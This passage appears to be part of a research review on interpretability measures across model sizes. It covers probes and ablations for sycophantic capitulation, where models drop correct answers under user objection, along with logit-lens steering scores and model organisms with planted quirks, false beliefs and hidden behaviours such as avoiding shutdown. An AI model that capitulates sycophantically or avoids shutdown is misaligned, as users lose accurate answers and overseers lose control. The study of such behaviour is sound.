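Only the directions from the three models with at least 7 billion parameters pass. Every model except the smallest exceeds its shuffled-label threshold, so a weak signal is present at most sizes. As a positive control, Aamir and Bin Adil used the same procedure to tell conversations with an objection from those without one, and the AUROC was 1.000 in all eight models. This rules out a broken procedure, but the control is too easy to rule out a shortage of examples.

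The study gives no confidence intervals for the AUROCs. If each matched question supplied one or two flips and two or three holds, the sampling error would be roughly ±0.07 for most of these models. That error can't readily explain the jump from 0.617 to 0.778 in Qwen, but it could readily explain the fall to 0.720 at 14 billion parameters and the 0.010 margin by which Llama-3.1-8B passed. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that the 14-billion-parameter model may score lower because it flipped so rarely, which left fewer examples.

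The jump is also specific to Qwen. In Llama, the AUROC rises gradually. The two smaller Llama models are derived from the largest, so they may have inherited some of its structure.

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the jump in Qwen's AUROC is separate from the change in its behavior, because the behavior changes smoothly. The flip rate divided by the recovery rate falls steadily, from 5.0 to 0.7 in Qwen and from 3.6 to 1.0 in Llama. Their prediction that objections would destroy more correct answers than they repaired at every size was wrong.

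But most of the decline comes from the recovery rate, and the probe doesn't cover recoveries. In each family, the flip rates of the smallest and largest models differ by only about 3 percentage points. The flip rate doesn't follow the AUROC either, since Qwen's flip rate peaks at 1.5 billion parameters. The two measures don't conflict, because a model can flip rarely and still have activations that clearly distinguish flips from holds.

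### What three ablations can show

Aamir and Bin Adil removed the direction at every layer and counted flips on questions they had not used to compute it:

| Model | AUROC | Flip rate before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Ablation share, floor 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) | −7% |
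| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) | 27% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of replies that committed to no answer fell only from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, so the model was sticking to its answers more often, not just evading the question. The other two models showed no detectable effect.

They conclude that probe quality, but not statistical significance, predicts whether a direction has a causal role. They base the claim about significance on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the direction scored well above its shuffled-label threshold but ablating it had no clear effect.

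Three models are too few to support the first half of the claim. The estimated effects do not follow the order of the AUROCs, since the direction that failed the gate reduced flips slightly and the one that barely passed did not. The estimated effect is 2.7 percentage points greater in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one, but the interval for that difference is about −2.7 to +8.0, so ablation may work equally well in both. The difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B is better supported, at 6.2 points with an interval of about 1.3 to 11.1, but those models come from different families. Even if the two measures were unrelated, the model with the highest AUROC would show the largest effect one time in three.

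Llama-3.1-8B had more matched questions than Qwen2.5-7B, so a lack of examples doesn't explain its result. The study did not include ablating a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B. Its control is the rejected direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so it is less certain that the 4.8-point reduction is specific to the direction ablated in Qwen2.5-7B.

Qwen2.5-14B would have been a useful fourth case, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed its ablation to stay within their spending limit. Their pre-registered plan required the ablation because the model's direction passed. They predict that the ablation would have no effect, because the model's AUROC is close to that of Llama-3.1-8B.

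### Detecting the objection

A confound in the design could affect both measures. Each model was given each question once with each kind of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always follow different kinds of objection. The activations come from the end of the prompt, just after the objection, so a direction that separates flips from holds may partly separate kinds of objection, such as plain doubt and distress.

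Aamir and Bin Adil found signs of this when they repeated the analysis on individual attention heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 percent of the heads in the first layer exceeded their own shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25 percent in the middle third of the network. Heads in the first layer have combined information between tokens only once, which Aamir and Bin Adil consider too little to reveal whether the model is about to capitulate.

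The confound should be stronger in models whose flips are concentrated under one kind of objection. Qwen2.5-7B flipped on 49 questions under plain doubt but not distress, and on only 15 under distress but not plain doubt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 19 and 45. For Qwen2.5-3B, which had a low AUROC, they were nearly balanced at 35 and 28. Across all eight models, the ratio of the larger count to the smaller has a rank correlation of 0.64 with AUROC. The correlation is 0.86 without Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had only 17 matched questions. Some of the rise in AUROC with model size could therefore come from how unevenly the models respond to the two kinds of objection.

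As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction within each kind of objection. All 46 cosines between these directions were positive, which is evidence that the main direction does more than detect the objection. But the cosines in Qwen2.5-7B were as low as 0.10, and the check does not measure how much of the AUROC remains without the confound. Computing the AUROC only from pairs of replies to the same kind of objection would show this.

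The ablation result doesn't settle the question. If the direction encodes the objection, removing the direction could make the model respond less to the objection, which would also reduce flips.

### Hazards in the measurement

The follow-up study describes five choices that affected its results, the first of which is numerical precision. Running the same model in either of two common 16-bit formats instead of 32-bit changed the label of about one exchange in ten. A researcher who saves memory by running only the large models at reduced precision could mistake these label changes for an effect of model size.

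Counting replies that commit to no answer as capitulation can reverse a comparison. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain doubt caused more flips than distress, with an odds ratio of 0.41 for distress relative to doubt. Including uncommitted replies raised the ratio to 1.47, although this difference was not statistically significant.

Wording also matters. The original phrasings led to uncommitted replies in 0.9 percent of exchanges, but three of the new ones did so in 25 to 30 percent. In between 50 and 99 percent of the uncommitted replies, the model rejected the premise. For example, when told that its own friends disagreed, a model might reply that it has no friends. The earlier study had found a large difference between kinds of objection in Llama-3.2-1B, but this difference disappeared once each kind had five wordings.

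Another hazard is that the ablation software made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself in 13 percent of exchanges, compared with under 1 percent in the ordinary software. The repetition rate was the same with and without the ablation, so it does not bias the comparison, but the experiment tested a model that was behaving abnormally.

The same result can pass one statistical threshold and fail another. The best head in Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.840, above the 0.821 threshold that corrects for searching 784 heads. It still failed the pre-registered test because it fell below a second threshold of 0.924, the average of that head's own shuffled scores plus two standard deviations. The shuffled scores include occasional extreme values, which inflate the standard deviation and therefore the threshold.

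The judge is another source of error. It agreed with one of the researchers on 81 percent of 200 exchanges, but these all came from two of the smallest models, so its error rate on the larger ones is unknown.

### A score that predicts steering

Billa predicts steering with the logit lens, which applies a model's output weights directly to an intermediate activation. His score is the share of prompts on which this gives the right word. He calculated the highest score across layers for each of up to 24 pairs of answers, such as Europe and Asia or even and odd. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, this highest score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

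These correlations compare concepts within one model. They show that the score helps to predict which concepts a given model can be steered toward, not whether a larger model is easier to steer. Billa's Pythia models allow a comparison across sizes:

| Pythia parameters | Average score | Average steering effect | Correlation across concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.42 |
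| 410 million | 0.075 | 0.038 | 0.71 |
| 1 billion | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.68 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.111 | 0.030 | 0.86 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.118 | 0.037 | 0.86 |

The score rises with each increase in model size, growing by more than half from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, while the steering effect is about the same at both sizes. In this table, Billa counts a concept as steerable if its score exceeds 0.1, regardless of the measured steering effect, so the increase from 5 to 9 steerable concepts is not separate evidence.

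Concepts that the model barely represents also raise the correlation, since they score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. Only 9 and 12 concepts remain in those models, so correlations of that size could arise by chance even if the measures were unrelated. In the other three models, the correlation stays between 0.84 and 0.93.

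Both quantities also depend on depth. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation across layers and concepts was 0.78, but a related measure that controls for layer number gave 0.51. The length of the steering vector may be another shared cause, because Billa adds the raw difference of averages. Across ten concepts he lists for Gemma-2-2B, the vector's length ranges from 2.4 to 149, and its rank correlation is about 0.7 with the steering effect and 0.6 with the score. Steering every concept at the same relative strength would show how much of the agreement remains.

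Trained probes agreed much less with steering. In Gemma-2-2B, they were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch for the logit lens, which cannot decode some Function Vectors that steer a model. A nonlinear probe seemed to recover the answers in an object-color task, but a control probe trained on a meaningless version of the task did at least as well in all six models.

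Whether probing and steering agree can depend on how a researcher builds the direction. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used each direction both to detect a behavior and to steer Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and for recognizing high-stakes situations, logistic regression (a standard way of training a linear classifier) gave better detectors, while differences of averages steered better. For sycophancy, differences of averages detected better and logistic regression steered better, a reversal they attribute partly to the data. The best layer for steering was sometimes much earlier than the best layer for detection.

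The choice of classification method could create a trend with model size. According to Bajwa and Poesio, Marks and Tegmark found in 2024 that differences of averages classified true and false statements less accurately than logistic regression in Llama-2-7B, but about equally well in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. A researcher who used only differences of averages might therefore see a steeper improvement with size than one who used logistic regression.

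### Planting a property of known strength

No published series of models of different sizes has a known answer to check these measures against. Separately trained models differ in more than size, and Wu and colleagues note that model families rarely come in the same sizes, so the effects of family and size are hard to separate. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deliberately training a behavior into models, known as model organisms.

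In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) came close to the required test. They trained harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or false beliefs about baking cakes, into two models with about 1 billion parameters. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training until the versions showed the quirk about equally often. They then applied four interpretability methods to 61 models.

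Readings differed widely between versions of a model with the same behavior. One method used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle identified the quirk in 41 percent of tests on the directly trained models, but in only 16 percent on models that had learned it by imitating another model's replies. The ranking of training methods changed between quirks and sometimes between the two base models. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so random variation in training is an unlikely explanation.

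How often a behavior occurs therefore does not determine how visible it is inside a model. Szablewski and colleagues did not vary model size or plant one quirk at several strengths, but they recommend doing both next.

Planted properties may also be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It compared each with the original model on random web text and found that the difference in activations, even on the first few tokens, revealed the topic of the extra training. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues using activation oracles, however, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four.

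This collection includes the same five false facts planted in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. Two sizes are a start, but they are too few to establish a trend across model sizes. The experiments also tested whether the training topic was recognizable, not whether a measure recovered a known strength.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) planted false facts in models and tested whether the models represented them as true. Two kinds of probe gave different results. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on general knowledge classified most of the planted falsehoods as true. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained specifically to find planted falsehoods distinguished most of them from true statements, missing only the most plausible. Because both the probe and the model size changed, the comparison is little help in isolating the effect of size. Using a wider set of tests, Slocum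 and colleagues do report that planted beliefs are at least as deep in larger models.

None of these studies plants one property at several known strengths and several widths and then applies the four measures. A decisive test would start with models that have the same depth, data and training method and differ only in width, with several training runs at each. Researchers would then train each model to capitulate at set rates, such as 10, 25 and 40 percent, and confirm the rates on new questions. They would fix the procedure for each measure in advance, choose layers and strengths on separate prompts, and fit

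measured value = a + b·s + c·log₂ d + e·s·log₂ d

where s is the planted rate and d is the width. A useful measure has a clearly positive b. If c is not zero, the measure changes with width even at the same planted rate. If e is not zero, its sensitivity to the property changes with width. Three invented measures illustrate the possible results:

| | Width 1,024, planted 10% | Width 1,024, planted 40% | Width 4,096, planted 10% | Width 4,096, planted 40% |
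|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by width | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Shifted by width | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| More sensitive at greater width | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

On the 40 percent models alone, the second and third measures would both seem to show that capitulation gets stronger with width. As with steering, c and e can be called negligible only if their intervals lie entirely within a margin chosen beforehand.

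The test should plant the behavior in several ways, since Szablewski and colleagues found that the method of planting affects the readings. It should also include models with other planted behaviors, to check that a measure of capitulation does not respond to just any unusual training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used a similar design with five models, each with a different planted behavior, such as sycophancy or avoiding shutdown. It tested every model for all five behaviors. Retraining 5 percent of a model's parameters brought out the hidden behavior in four of the models, but only when the new training data matched that behavior.

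Even in a well-run test, the researcher controls how often the model capitulates, not how strongly its activations represent capitulation. A wide model might need a smaller internal change than a narrow one to capitulate at the same rate. Duplicating a model with a planted property, as described earlier, avoids this problem because any change in a measure must then come from the measurement. This check is exact and takes little compute, but the duplicated model doesn't use its extra width for anything new, so passing the check doesn't show that a measure works on wide models that do.
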